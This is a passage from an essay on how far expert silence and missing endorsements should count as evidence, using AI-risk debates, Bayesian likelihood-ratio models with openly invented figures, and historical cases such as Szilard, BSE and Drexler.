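The length of an expert silence matters only if someone was investigating the claim during that time. A sceptic could point out that 46 years had passed since Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers's long academic treatment of the argument was only a year old, and the Institute had published much of its own case as blog posts.

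The silence was also incomplete. Chalmers and Bostrom took the danger seriously, and Hanson and Goertzel publicly disagreed with the Institute. An ordinary observer would have missed most of this because it happened on blogs and at small conferences.

The silence of AI researchers in 2011 was therefore weak evidence against the general claim. An observer could learn more from the few people who had studied the arguments. Hanson had studied them and rejected the strong claim, and anyone could check his reasons.

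### The conditions in 2026

By 2026, some people do have the job of examining the claim. Governments and AI companies employ researchers to test advanced systems for dangerous abilities, and academics publish on the subject. This work covers the general claim better than the strong one. Researchers can test whether an existing model helps people attack computer networks, but the strong claim concerns systems far more capable than humans, which nobody can test yet.

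Fewer people are familiar with the arguments about AI risk than the subject's fame might suggest. Most of Field's respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", so an observer still can't assume that an eminent AI researcher has read the case for catastrophe.

Experts have had enough time to consider the general arguments, since *Superintelligence* came out twelve years ago, but they may not have had enough to judge a new system. If a company releases a model in September, the absence of expert warnings in October may only mean nobody has finished testing it.

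The biggest change is that experts are no longer silent about the general claim of AI risk. Many eminent researchers have endorsed it and others, such as LeCun, have rejected it, so an observer has to weigh endorsement against dissent. One researcher's silence can still be informative, and more so than in 2011, because someone who works on AI has almost certainly heard of the worry. But it is ambiguous, since a researcher might decline to sign a public statement because they think it is false, dislike its wording, or never sign such things.

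Statements by famous researchers now reach the public easily, though caveats spread less widely than alarms or dismissals. Someone who reads only one side's newsletters may also hear of every endorsement and hardly any dissent, or the reverse.

The organisational claim has received much less coverage. Few people outside the small field of AI safety have reason to study a particular group's research, and Open Philanthropy had to arrange its own review of MIRI's. When a Nobel laureate says nothing about such a group, the most likely explanation is that the laureate has never looked at its work.

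### Why an informed expert might say nothing

Experts who have never considered AI risk have no opinion to share, and lack of attention probably explains most of the silence before 2014. Experts who know the arguments may also keep quiet, and what an observer should infer depends on why.

Specialisation is one reason experts may stay silent about AI risk. Joshi argued in 2025, as Levy reports it, that experts are expert only in "sub-sub-fields" and otherwise have to trust other people, much as laypeople do. Levy goes further, arguing that even within their specialities scientists use tools they do not fully understand and data they gathered with others. The case for AI risk combines claims about learning algorithms, economics, politics and the nature of goals. A researcher in computer vision may have a firm view on one step but no view on the conclusion, and a careful researcher will hesitate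 to judge the whole argument. Silence for this reason is close to neutral evidence. The experts who do speak about the whole argument may also be the less cautious ones, whichever side they take.

Other experts stay silent because they fear for their reputations. Karnofsky heard in 2013 that this was true of some AI researchers. If it was, the public record then understated how many researchers were worried about AI risk. But his evidence was second-hand and doesn't show whether there were many such researchers.

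An expert's employer may prefer silence too. Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* imagines a dictatorship whose economists report good news and whose meteorologists forecast the weather. Economists who reported bad news have vanished. Joshi argues that citizens should trust the forecasts much more than the economics, even if they can find no mistake in the economists' graphs. AI companies are not dictatorships, but an employee who thinks the company's main product could cause a catastrophe may suffer for saying so, while one who thinks it safe can say so without that risk. Reassurance or silence from such employees is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from someone who can speak freely. Employers can also have reasons to welcome talk of powerful and dangerous AI, so a financial interest doesn't always favour silence.

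Confidentiality stops people from revealing specific facts, such as internal test results, but they can usually still say in general terms whether they are worried. It can also hide weaknesses in whatever is kept secret, a problem Karnofsky had encountered with the Singularity Institute's unpublished techniques.

### Asking people why they are silent

An outsider can sometimes ask the silent experts directly. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a Less Wrong post from around June 2022, tried to find out why bloggers who shared many of the forum's interests seldom wrote about AI risk. It took 21 writers from the list of blogs that the writer Scott Alexander linked to and sorted them by their stance on the claim that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) was among the most important existential risks. Six agreed, two were ambivalent, five disagreed at least in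 part, and eight had stated no opinion.

Most of these bloggers were not AI experts, so the exercise does not measure what AI researchers think. It is still useful because many of them had probably encountered MIRI's arguments, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their silence. The author listed eight possible reasons for it, including disagreement, specialisation, the difficulty of the subject, fear of looking weird, and worry that a bad explanation would prejudice readers against a better one. The author estimated that disagreement explained at least five cases and perhaps nine, and specialisation another five.

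The author applied reasoning like Goldberg's to three of the bloggers with no stated opinion, writing that they had probably come across the arguments and would have written about them if they had found them true and important. The writers of two other blogs on the list then replied, and their answers show how easily that reasoning fails.

The author had counted *Applied Divinity Studies* as agreeing because a document by its writer put AI risk at about half of all existential risk. The writer explained that the number came from the philosopher Toby Ord, and that they had used it in a calculation without much thought. They did think AI risk was important, but hadn't written about it because they had nothing clever to say and, after spending a few days on the subject every couple of years, had concluded that others were better suited to it.

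The post had listed *Nintil*'s writer as a dissenter. In 2021 he had endorsed an argument that superhuman intelligence would bring diminishing returns in an unpredictable world. By June 2022 he no longer thought this argument showed there was nothing to worry about, because AI systems could still work much faster than people and do many things at once. He said he did not write about the risk because he had become specialised, disliked repeating other people, thought AGI was still some way off, and expected more motivated people to handle the problem. He also said that even if an asteroid had an 80% chance of hitting the Earth within a year, he would not do much about it unless success depended on him.

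Two replies are a tiny sample, and people who answer such posts may be unusual. But in both cases a careful reader had drawn the wrong conclusion from the public record, because the apparent endorsement was a borrowed number and the dissent was out of date. The post also classed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as partly disagreeing, based on remarks from 2017, but a commenter pointed out that he had since started working on AI safety.

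AI researchers' reasons matter more than bloggers' reasons. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed researchers and asked what they thought of the main arguments for AI risk. Interviews like these can show whether a researcher has a rebuttal ready or is hearing the argument for the first time, which counting signatures cannot.

### Pressure that works in one direction

People who keep quiet out of fear may not admit it when asked, but an observer who knows about the pressure can allow for it. Joshi illustrates the effect of such pressure with three engineers who look after a dam. All three know that the materials are good and the structure is well designed. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others do not: the rainfall has been unusually high, the spillway has defects, or the outlet pipe is poorly maintained. Local politicians have staked their reputations on the dam, so nobody mentions problems.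 If the five facts carry equal weight, each engineer sees two reasons for confidence and one for worry, and concludes that the dam will hold. If they pooled their knowledge, they would have three reasons for worry and two for confidence, and would conclude that it will break.

An engineer who knows about the pressure should therefore be less confident that the dam is safe, even without learning what the others know. Joshi compares this to drawing marbles from the top of a jar. Drawing eight blue marbles and two red ones suggests that most marbles in the jar are blue. But if the red marbles are heavier and sink when someone shakes the jar, the same draw is much weaker evidence that most are blue.

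Social pressure to stay quiet makes experts' silence weaker evidence against a claim, but it doesn't show what they privately believe. An advocate in 2011 could fairly say that AI researchers' silence was less informative because they feared seeming unserious, but not that most of them secretly agreed, since many had not thought about AI risk at all.

The same argument applies inside communities that worry about AI, where sceptics have something to lose. One of the eight reasons in the Less Wrong post was that people engaged in AI risk are a challenging audience and that Yudkowsky might get angry. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that the subject was so complicated it made his head hurt. A commenter suggested that Cowen was being polite and did not think rogue AI likely enough to bother with. The author found this believable because Cowen's grant programme funded many effective altruists,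 and an open attack might alienate them. This was a guess about Cowen's motives, and he had openly ranked nuclear war as by far the greater risk. But it shows that people in that community could see a reason for a sceptic to hold back.

People may also choose not to argue with a group if they expect it to attribute their disagreement to inferior rationality, as Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute often did. A donor or employee who hears few objections inside an AI safety organisation should therefore ask how it treats people who object.

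The pressure to stay quiet can also shift from one side to the other as a view gains ground. Joshi draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who described a "spiral of silence" in which people who think their opinion is losing fall quiet while those who think theirs is winning speak up. Which side prevails depends on who is louder and better organised, and it need not be the side that is right. If this has happened in the debate over AI risk, some of the growth in endorsements since 2014 came from people who were already worried and now felt free to say so, and some researchers who doubt the danger may have stopped voicing their doubts. Nobody can measure either effect from public statements alone.

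Joshi thinks pressure can sometimes help the public. For example, experts who know that a study linking a vaccine to autism used a small sample can discourage people from spreading it. An AI researcher might say that colleagues who laughed at AI risk in 2011 were doing the same. Joshi's test is whether the pressure depends on the quality of the evidence or only on the conclusion. Criticising a paper for bad statistics passes, but punishing a rigorous paper for an unwelcome result does not. Amodei's complaint that "friendly" AI was too vague an idea also passes, whereas a researcher who treated the whole subject as a joke gave the Institute no argument to answer.

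The test applies equally to how a community worried about AI risk treats its sceptics. Joshi admits that it is often hard to tell which kind of pressure is at work, and suggests being most suspicious where people have an emotional stake in a conclusion. Anyone who has devoted a career to preventing an AI catastrophe or to building AI has such a stake.

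## How far should missing endorsements lower a probability?

Experts who have never looked at a claim, or who are afraid to discuss it, are unlikely to endorse it even if it is true. Their missing endorsements should therefore lower the claim's probability less than those of experts who have studied it and speak freely.

### From one expert to a likelihood ratio

A conscientious expert endorses a claim only after examining the case for it, finding the case convincing, and deciding to say so in public. Let *a* be the probability that the expert examines the case, and *s* the probability that an expert who finds it convincing says so. Experts should be easier to convince of true claims than of false ones, so let $c_1$ be the probability that the case convinces an expert who examines it if the claim is true, and $c_0$ the same probability if the claim is false.

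The expert then endorses the claim with probability $a \cdot c_1 \cdot s$ if it is true and $a \cdot c_0 \cdot s$ if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a missing endorsement is

$$\frac{1 - a \cdot c_1 \cdot s}{1 - a \cdot c_0 \cdot s}$$

Historians have a similar problem when an ancient writer fails to mention an event. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed for such cases. For a report of the event to exist today, the writer must have noticed the event and recorded it, and the record must have survived. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the writer's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.67, a report would be unlikely even if the event happened, so the silence raises that probability to less than 60%.

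The method assumes that the writer would almost never report an event that did not happen. But experts sometimes endorse false claims, so the model for experts needs $c_0$ as well.

The table applies the model to a claim with a starting probability of 20%, with $c_1$ = 0.6 and $c_0$ = 0.2. All the inputs are invented. In the "neglected claim" column, few experts examine the case, and few of those it convinces would say so. In the "well-studied claim" column, nearly all experts examine it, and most of those it convinces would say so.

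| | Neglected claim | Well-studied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of examining the case (*a*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of speaking if convinced (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an endorsement if the claim is true | 1.8% | 43.2% |
| Chance of an endorsement if it is false | 0.6% | 14.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of one missing endorsement | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the claim after one missing endorsement | 19.8% | 14.2% |
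| – after ten independent ones | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| – after one endorsement | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| – after one considered rejection | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The columns differ because of the product of *a* and *s*. For the neglected claim, this product is only 0.03, so an observer would expect almost any given expert not to endorse the claim, whether it is true or false. About 34 missing endorsements of the neglected claim would provide as much evidence as one missing endorsement of the well-studied claim.

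An endorsement is equally strong evidence in both columns because *a* and *s* cancel. An expert who endorses the claim has already examined it and spoken, so only the chance of being convinced matters, which gives a ratio of $c_1/c_0$, or 3. One endorsement of the neglected claim therefore outweighs about 90 missing ones. When a field has mostly ignored a claim, someone who hears of one informed endorser should usually become more confident in it, even though nearly everyone else has said nothing.

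That result assumes that experts endorse only what convinces them. Suppose that another 1% of all experts would endorse the claim for unrelated reasons, such as friendship or a taste for ambitious technology. The chance that an expert endorses the neglected claim then becomes 2.8% if the claim is true and 1.6% if it is false, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.75. For the well-studied claim, the ratio falls only to about 2.9. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil backed the Singularity Institute for reasons unrelated to its arguments. That suspicion matters because a few such supporters can make up a large share of an obscure group's endorsements.

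### Silence and rejection

When an expert examines the case for a claim and rejects it, that rejection is evidence against the claim, because good cases convince more people than bad ones. With the invented numbers, 40% of experts who examine a true claim remain unconvinced, compared with 80% of those who examine a false one. The likelihood ratio of a public rejection by an expert who has examined the case is therefore 0.5, provided that experts who reject the claim are as willing to say so when it is true as when it is false.

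A missing endorsement can never lower the ratio below 0.5. The ratio would reach 0.5 if every expert examined the claim and every convinced expert spoke, because the observer would then know that each non-endorser had looked and been unconvinced.

Many public dismissals come from people who have not examined the claim. Suppose that 5% of the experts who have never looked at a neglected claim denounce it anyway, and that 30% of those who have looked and rejected it speak out. A denunciation then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83 and lowers the probability from 20% to 17%, rather than to 11%. If the critic addresses the actual argument, an observer can return to the 11% figure.

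The figure of 0.66 for the well-studied claim applies when an observer knows only that an expert has not endorsed it, and that expert may have rejected it in public. If the observer knows that the expert has said nothing at all, the right figure depends on how willing unconvinced experts are to speak:

- If they never bother to speak, silence has the full ratio of 0.66.
- If they are as willing to speak as convinced experts, silence has a ratio of exactly 1, because the chance that an expert speaks is then the same whether the claim is true or false.
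- If they speak 80% of the time and convinced experts only 20% of the time, silence has a ratio of about 1.56 and raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 28%.

Sceptics who argue from silence therefore have to assume that people who doubt a claim are less inclined to speak than people who believe it. That is often reasonable, since few scientists bother to refute claims they think are silly. But Karnofsky had heard that some AI researchers avoided the subject of AI risk for fear of seeming unserious, and researchers who dismissed it didn't run that risk. In a field like that, silence would be slight evidence for the claim. The effect would be tiny when few experts have examined the case. With *a* = 0.1, the ratio falls from 1.56 to about 1.03.

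### Ten experts or one

Ten missing endorsements of the well-studied claim cut its probability to 0.4% only if the experts are independent. If nine of them follow the tenth, the observer has learned only what one expert thinks, and the probability is about 14%.

Endorsements need the same discount when they aren't independent. Ten independent endorsements with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the probability from 20% to over 99.9%, but ten endorsements from people who all trust the same colleague would raise it only to 43%. An observer who treats a field's silence as the opinion of one influential professor cannot consistently count that professor's students separately when they later sign a warning.

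Most real groups of experts fall between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose estimates have related errors, and found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where *n* estimates are equally precise and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number is

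$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, ten estimates provide as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more estimates can't raise that figure above about 3.3. This is only a rough guide, because public endorsements are not numerical estimates. But if ten missing endorsements of the well-studied claim counted as 2.7 independent ones, they would lower its probability to about 8%.

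Experts can be dependent even if they don't copy each other. Wright (2024) points out in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that two experts who decide alone are still likely to see a problem in much the same way if they learned the same skills at the same institution from the same people. A hundred computer vision researchers might all miss a risk that arises from how firms compete. After hearing from the first few, we could learn more from one economist and one security specialist than from the other ninety-odd researchers.

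An observer should not necessarily discount experts who influence each other. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a formal proof that a consensus of more autonomous experts is more likely to be correct. Wright objects that the proof assumes autonomous and dependent experts are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under that assumption all their extra agreement is on falsehoods. If both groups were instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the dependent experts' consensus would be more likely to be correct.

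It therefore matters how the experts influence each other. Researchers who dismiss AI risk because a respected colleague ridiculed it add almost no evidence beyond that colleague's opinion. If two researchers work through the argument together and find a flaw that neither would have found alone, their opinions are also dependent, but their shared rejection may be stronger evidence than two separate ones.

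### Guessing the inputs

An observer can estimate *a*, the chance that an expert has examined the case, by asking experts what they have read. Only about 37% of Field's respondents knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, so at most that share could have examined any version of the argument that depends on it. The share who have examined it fully is presumably lower.

Estimating *s* is harder, since people who keep quiet out of fear may not admit it. An organisation can at least say whether it asked for endorsements. Muehlhauser admitted that the Singularity Institute had not tried very hard to get them, which suggests a low *s* for the organisational claim, because few people volunteer a testimonial.

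The observer must also allow for endorsements that never reach them. Milstead shows how quickly an argument from silence weakens when it depends on two writers. One Victorian critic of the Gospels argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not mention that he did. That argument works only if Papias would have noticed the Gospels and mentioned them in a work that survived, and Eusebius would have done the same with Papias's mention. Even if each of these six steps had a probability of 0.6, the silence would barely raise the critic's starting probability of 50%.

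Someone who learns about AI researchers from newspapers relies on a similar chain. If such a reader had an independent 50% chance of hearing about each expert's endorsement, ten missing endorsements of the well-studied claim would leave its probability at 4.4%. That is about ten times the probability for an observer who would hear about every endorsement.

The hardest inputs to know are $c_1$ and $c_0$, how often experts would be convinced if the claim were true and how often if it were false. Asking experts cannot settle these rates, because the claim has only one truth value, and that value is in dispute. A track record would help, but there are few past cases of experts judging a technology that did not yet exist.

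The results are sensitive to these two numbers. Suppose the case for AI risk is appealing enough to convince half of the experts who examine it even if it is false, so that $c_0$ is 0.5. One endorsement would then raise the probability from 20% to only 23%, and ten missing endorsements of the well-studied claim would leave it at 7% rather than 0.4%. Anyone who thinks experts are easily persuaded of AI risk, even if the case for it is false, must therefore give less weight to their silence as well as to their support.

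An observer may also be unsure whether a claim is neglected or well studied. Suppose the two are equally likely, whether or not the claim is true, and none of ten experts endorses it. The probability of the claim then falls from 20% to about 15%, much closer to the result for a neglected claim than for a well-studied one. If nearly all the experts had examined the claim and most would speak if convinced, the chance that none would endorse it is only 21% if it is false and less than 1% if it is true. That outcome is nearly certain if most of them had never looked at the claim. The lack of endorsements therefore raises the probability that the claim is neglected from 50% to 84%.

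Karnofsky was wrong to believe early on that there was a hidden rebuttal to the Institute's arguments, because widespread silence among experts was at least as good a sign that they had not considered those arguments as that they had a rebuttal.

Even if each missing endorsement is very weak evidence, the silence of a whole field can be much stronger evidence. If a hundred independent experts all failed to endorse the neglected claim, its probability would fall from 20% to about 7%. If one of the hundred endorsed it, the probability would be about 18%, so a count of silent experts is misleading without the number who spoke.

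### Faint praise

Some prominent people support an organisation without saying whether its work is good. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute money and Tallinn praised its staff, but neither said much about its research.

Psychologists have studied how people interpret such omissions. A reference for a student applying to read mathematics might say only that he is punctual and polite. These are good qualities, yet the reference lowers most readers' opinion of him, because a teacher who could have praised his mathematics presumably would have. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, explain the effect by separating three things that a referee can do about a hypothesis *h*, such as "James is a good mathematician". The referee can affirm it, deny it, or say nothing about it, which they write as *n*. The omission counts against James when

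$$P(n \mid h) < P(n \mid \text{not-}h)$$

This inequality holds for a referee who knows James's mathematics, wants to help him and will not lie. A referee who knows nothing about his mathematics would leave it out either way, so the inequality does not hold for them.

An experiment tested this on 95 students at Cardiff University, who read a fictional application from James and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read a remark that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell when the remark came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-level course, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had first praised James's ability in mathematics, the remark raised ratings further.

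The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if he had it and if he did not. Among the 62 who had read only the weak praise, all but four gave estimates that should produce the faint praise effect, and none of those four showed it. The ratings the model predicted from each student's estimates correlated at 0.43 with the ratings they gave. That is respectable for a model that was not fitted to the data, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between students. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was also only just significant, on a one-sided test. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), Harris and colleagues again traced the fall in belief to critical evidence that the referee had left out.

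Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested a similar idea on 723 people with a game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. Five sticks are hidden, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is more than five inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that it is, and may show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick is above the five-inch mark, but if it is the longest this contestant can find, the other four are no longer than six inches.

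Before judging, the participants said which stick they thought a contestant would show. The 67% who expected the strongest available evidence treated a weak stick as evidence against the contestant, rating it 34.7 on average, where 50 was neutral. The others stayed neutral on average, at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

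These results mean that an observer assessing an AI risk organisation should ask whether the person praising it is more like the teacher or the tutor. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he knew little about the Institute's research, so his failure to praise it was close to neutral evidence. If a specialist had read its papers closely but wrote to donors only about the importance of its mission, the donors would have a reason to worry.

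Suppose that a friendly specialist would praise the research 70% of the time if it were good and 20% of the time if it were poor. Leaving it out would have a likelihood ratio of 0.375 and would lower a donor's probability that the research is good from 50% to 27%. For a friendly celebrity who would mention it 10% of the time if it were good and 5% if it were poor, the same omission would lower the probability only to 49%. (These figures are also invented.)

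The same person can be well placed to answer one question but not another. Thiel was in no position to judge mathematical research, but he knew whether he agreed with the Institute's mission. His failure to say so on the record gave Karnofsky more evidence about Thiel's opinions than about the quality of the Institute's papers.

The donor also has to consider how much room the person had to comment on the group. Someone who signs an open letter cannot add a paragraph about a particular group, and someone who gives one sentence to a fundraising page may write about the cause because that makes a better sentence. But if a specialist praises a group's aims by calling AI risk urgent, and says nothing about the group's work despite knowing it well, they have endorsed the claim about AI risk and given some evidence against the claim that the group's work is good.

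### Silence from people with something to sell

When a friend of a research group says nothing about its research, that silence counts against the research, because the friend would have liked to praise it. By the same reasoning, silence from someone who would like to deny a danger can be evidence that the danger is real.

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models this reasoning with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities so that learning one changes the estimates of the others. The variables include whether a hypothesis is true, whether the speaker has the expertise to know, which answer the speaker wants people to believe, how strongly they want this, and how important it is for them to be accurate.

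In the network, speakers with no strong preference say what they believe, or nothing if they have no belief. Speakers with a strong preference give the answer they like whenever they believe it. If they believe the opposite, they lie when accuracy matters little and stay silent when it matters a lot. A knowledgeable speaker's silence therefore suggests that they would like to give a particular answer but think it is false.

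In their first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of the governing party, and faced the question either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would want to confirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which the politician would want to deny.

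A separate group of 49 people estimated the politician's bias, expertise and need for accuracy before hearing about the silence. Young and colleagues fed these estimates into the network and compared its predictions with the conclusions of the 325 participants. The predictions explained 98% of the variance in the average answers to the eight dialogues. Participants took silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to say, and more strongly so when the politician was an expert or had to be accurate.

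The 98% figure describes eight averages, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. The study also shows how people infer from silence but doesn't show that they infer correctly. Participants never learned whether the reforms had worked, and nobody checked whether the network's assumptions hold for real politicians.

An earlier study by Young and colleagues only partly fitted the expected pattern. Its 185 participants read about an employee who said nothing when asked whether a colleague had committed misconduct. Their answers followed the pattern when the silent employee was the colleague's friend. When he was an enemy, participants should have drawn the strongest conclusions from his silence if he knew the colleague's work well or was asked at an official enquiry, but they did the opposite. Young and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected employees to protect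 each other out of loyalty, though they had not found a version of the network that included loyalty and reproduced the results. A programming error also lost some of the data.

Other evidence suggests that people often infer too little from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' publications seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left out.

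Suppose a researcher whose employer sells AI systems would like to deny that advanced AI is dangerous. When asked directly at a legislative hearing whether the general claim is true, the researcher does not answer. Assume there is an 80% chance that the researcher's preference is strong, a 70% chance that they feel bound to be accurate, and a 70% chance that they know enough to have the right answer. Under the network's rules, they would stay silent 62% of the time if the claim were true and 23% of the time if it were false, so their silence would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to about 40%.

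The result depends heavily on how likely the researcher is to know the answer. If that chance is only 30%, the silence raises the probability to just 25%, because ignorance becomes the more likely explanation. That 30% is probably more realistic for a claim about systems that do not exist yet. The company's lawyers might also have told the researcher to say nothing. If the chance of that were 50%, the original 40% would again fall to about 25%.

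This reasoning also applies only to people who were asked. In both of Young and colleagues' studies, the silent person had avoided a direct question. Most AI researchers who have never mentioned catastrophe have not refused to answer any question, so the model gives no reason to count them as secret believers.

If the researcher denies the danger, that is some evidence against it, but how strong depends on how much a false denial would harm them. With the original figures, the denial would lower the probability from 20% to about 7%. If the chance that the researcher feels bound to be accurate were only 20%, as it might be in a promotional interview, it would lower the probability only to about 15%.

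A public warning from this researcher would be much stronger evidence than silence, because it would go against their interest. In the network it would prove the claim, but only because the rules exclude sincere mistakes, which real experts often make.

All of this assumes the observer knows which answer the researcher would prefer to give. If the employer is as likely to gain from talk of danger as from denying it, and the two motives are equally strong, the inferences cancel and the researcher's refusal to answer leaves the probability at 20%.

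## How have past warnings fared when prominent experts did not back them?

The rates in these calculations are invented. A record of every past warning, including who backed it and whether it came true, would let us calculate how often true and false warnings lacked support from prominent experts. Nobody has kept such a record, so we have only well-known stories and a few attempts to collect cases systematically.

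### Why vindicated outsiders are easy to find

Anyone defending a neglected warning can name an outsider whom experts ignored and events proved right. Outsiders who were wrong are harder to name, because people seldom write books about disasters that did not happen. Suppose that history contained 1,000 warnings, divided as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | True warnings | False warnings |
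|---|---|---|
| Eminent experts backed them | 20 | 50 |
| Eminent experts did not back them | 30 | 900 |

Only about 3% of the unbacked warnings were true, compared with 29% of the backed ones. Missing support has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 here. Calculating that ratio requires the numbers of true and false warnings, both with and without expert backing. A book about the 30 vindicated outsiders could correctly report that experts had failed to back most true warnings, but it would supply only one of those four numbers.

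Individual cases can still show why experts withheld support and what changed their minds.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in London. That same month he thought of a nuclear chain reaction that might release enormous explosive power. This was five years before the discovery of fission and twelve years before the atomic bomb (Bernstein, *Leo Szilard*, 1987).

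Rutherford was the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain and was speaking about his own subject. He was right about the reactions physicists knew in 1933, which took far more energy to produce than they released. But he could not have been rejecting Szilard's argument, because Szilard had not yet thought of it.

Other physicists did not back Szilard over the next few years because he did not want them to know about the chain reaction, so the silence of those who had never heard of it was no evidence against the idea. He patented it in secret in 1934. According to AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for historical precedents for early action on AI risk, the British military had agreed by 1936 to keep the patent secret.

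The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 changed physicists' minds within months. Szilard was by then urging them to withhold sensitive results, and many did. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate, rejected this policy and published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which was some of the best evidence for Szilard's claim. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that his paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

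Szilard then obtained perhaps the most impressive endorsement available, a letter to President Roosevelt signed by Albert Einstein and dated 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. But Grace's study found that the letter prompted an advisory committee on uranium that does not appear to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted the study's conclusions, and it had its own interest in a physicist who foresaw a dangerous technology.

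### BSE and the unfinished search

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. For the next ten years, ministers and officials told the public there was no evidence that beef was unsafe.

This kind of argument is sometimes sound. In *Public health reasoning*, Cummings (2013) says that "no evidence" justifies a conclusion when researchers have gathered essentially all the relevant knowledge and searched it exhaustively. She thinks both conditions held for scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. In 1987 a team led by Paul Brown published a 15-year investigation in France and a review of the world literature, and found no evidence that scrapie infected people.

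Scientists at the time used scrapie as their model for BSE, but the search Cummings describes was for human harm from scrapie. BSE was new, and diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms. Even if infected beef was dangerous, hardly any human cases would have appeared by 1990, so their absence was weak evidence of safety. That same year, a pet cat died of a similar disease, which was a reason to doubt the comparison because cats were not known to catch scrapie.

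In 1988 the British government set up a working party to advise it on BSE. Its chairman, Sir Richard Southwood, was an eminent zoologist, but neither he nor his three colleagues had active research experience of spongiform diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. The working party thought BSE was most unlikely to endanger people, and officials repeated this more often than its warning that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong.

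Some scientists did dissent. From 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey warned that BSE might infect people on a vast scale, and in December 1995 Sir Bernard Tomlinson, a distinguished neuropathologist, said he would not eat beefburgers. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) recounts that in the same month John Pattison, who chaired the government's expert committee on the disease, wrote a letter for newspaper publication that expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. Three months later the same committee concluded that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans.

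The public inquiry that followed blamed flawed science and poor communication. Ministers had responded to scientific fact but ignored early warnings that nobody could yet substantiate. Requiring proof guarantees a late response to any hazard whose effects take years to appear.

The dissenters were right that BSE could infect people, but the most alarming of them greatly overestimated how many would die. Krebs (2004), in *When Food Kills*, reported that Britain might eventually see as few as a few hundred deaths, and that even the most pessimistic expert assessments put the total below 5,000. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the human form so far. An observer in 1990 would have done best to accept that BSE might infect people while doubting the most alarming predictions of how many it would kill.

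Cummings also tested whether laypeople can tell when "no evidence" is informative. She gave 879 members of the public short accounts of real and invented health scares, and varied how complete the investigations were. She reports that people noticed the difference and adjusted their judgements accordingly. But her participants read how thorough each investigation had been, whereas British shoppers in 1990 had mostly heard only the conclusion.

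### Drexler's replicators

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that molecular machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" problem. Drexler had prominent supporters, but they were not chemists. Marvin Minsky, whose silence on AI risk later puzzled Kruel, wrote the book's foreword.

Chemists were mostly dismissive. The best-known critic, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued in 2001 that a machine could not build things atom by atom, because the "fingers" it needed to hold the atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines. In a 2003 print debate, Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works only in water, which limits what it can make, and he accused Drexler of frightening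 children.

Drexler and his readers could check Smalley's other objections, but his remark about children had no bearing on the chemistry. The following year, Drexler argued in a co-written paper that molecular manufacturing would not need free-ranging replicators, so a runaway accident was unlikely, though someone might still build such machines on purpose.

Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a self-replicating machine of the kind he feared. This doesn't prove that one is impossible, since nobody had built an atomic bomb by 1944 either. But nothing has happened to support the warning, and siding with the chemists in 2001 has so far done no harm.

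### Warnings that experts did endorse

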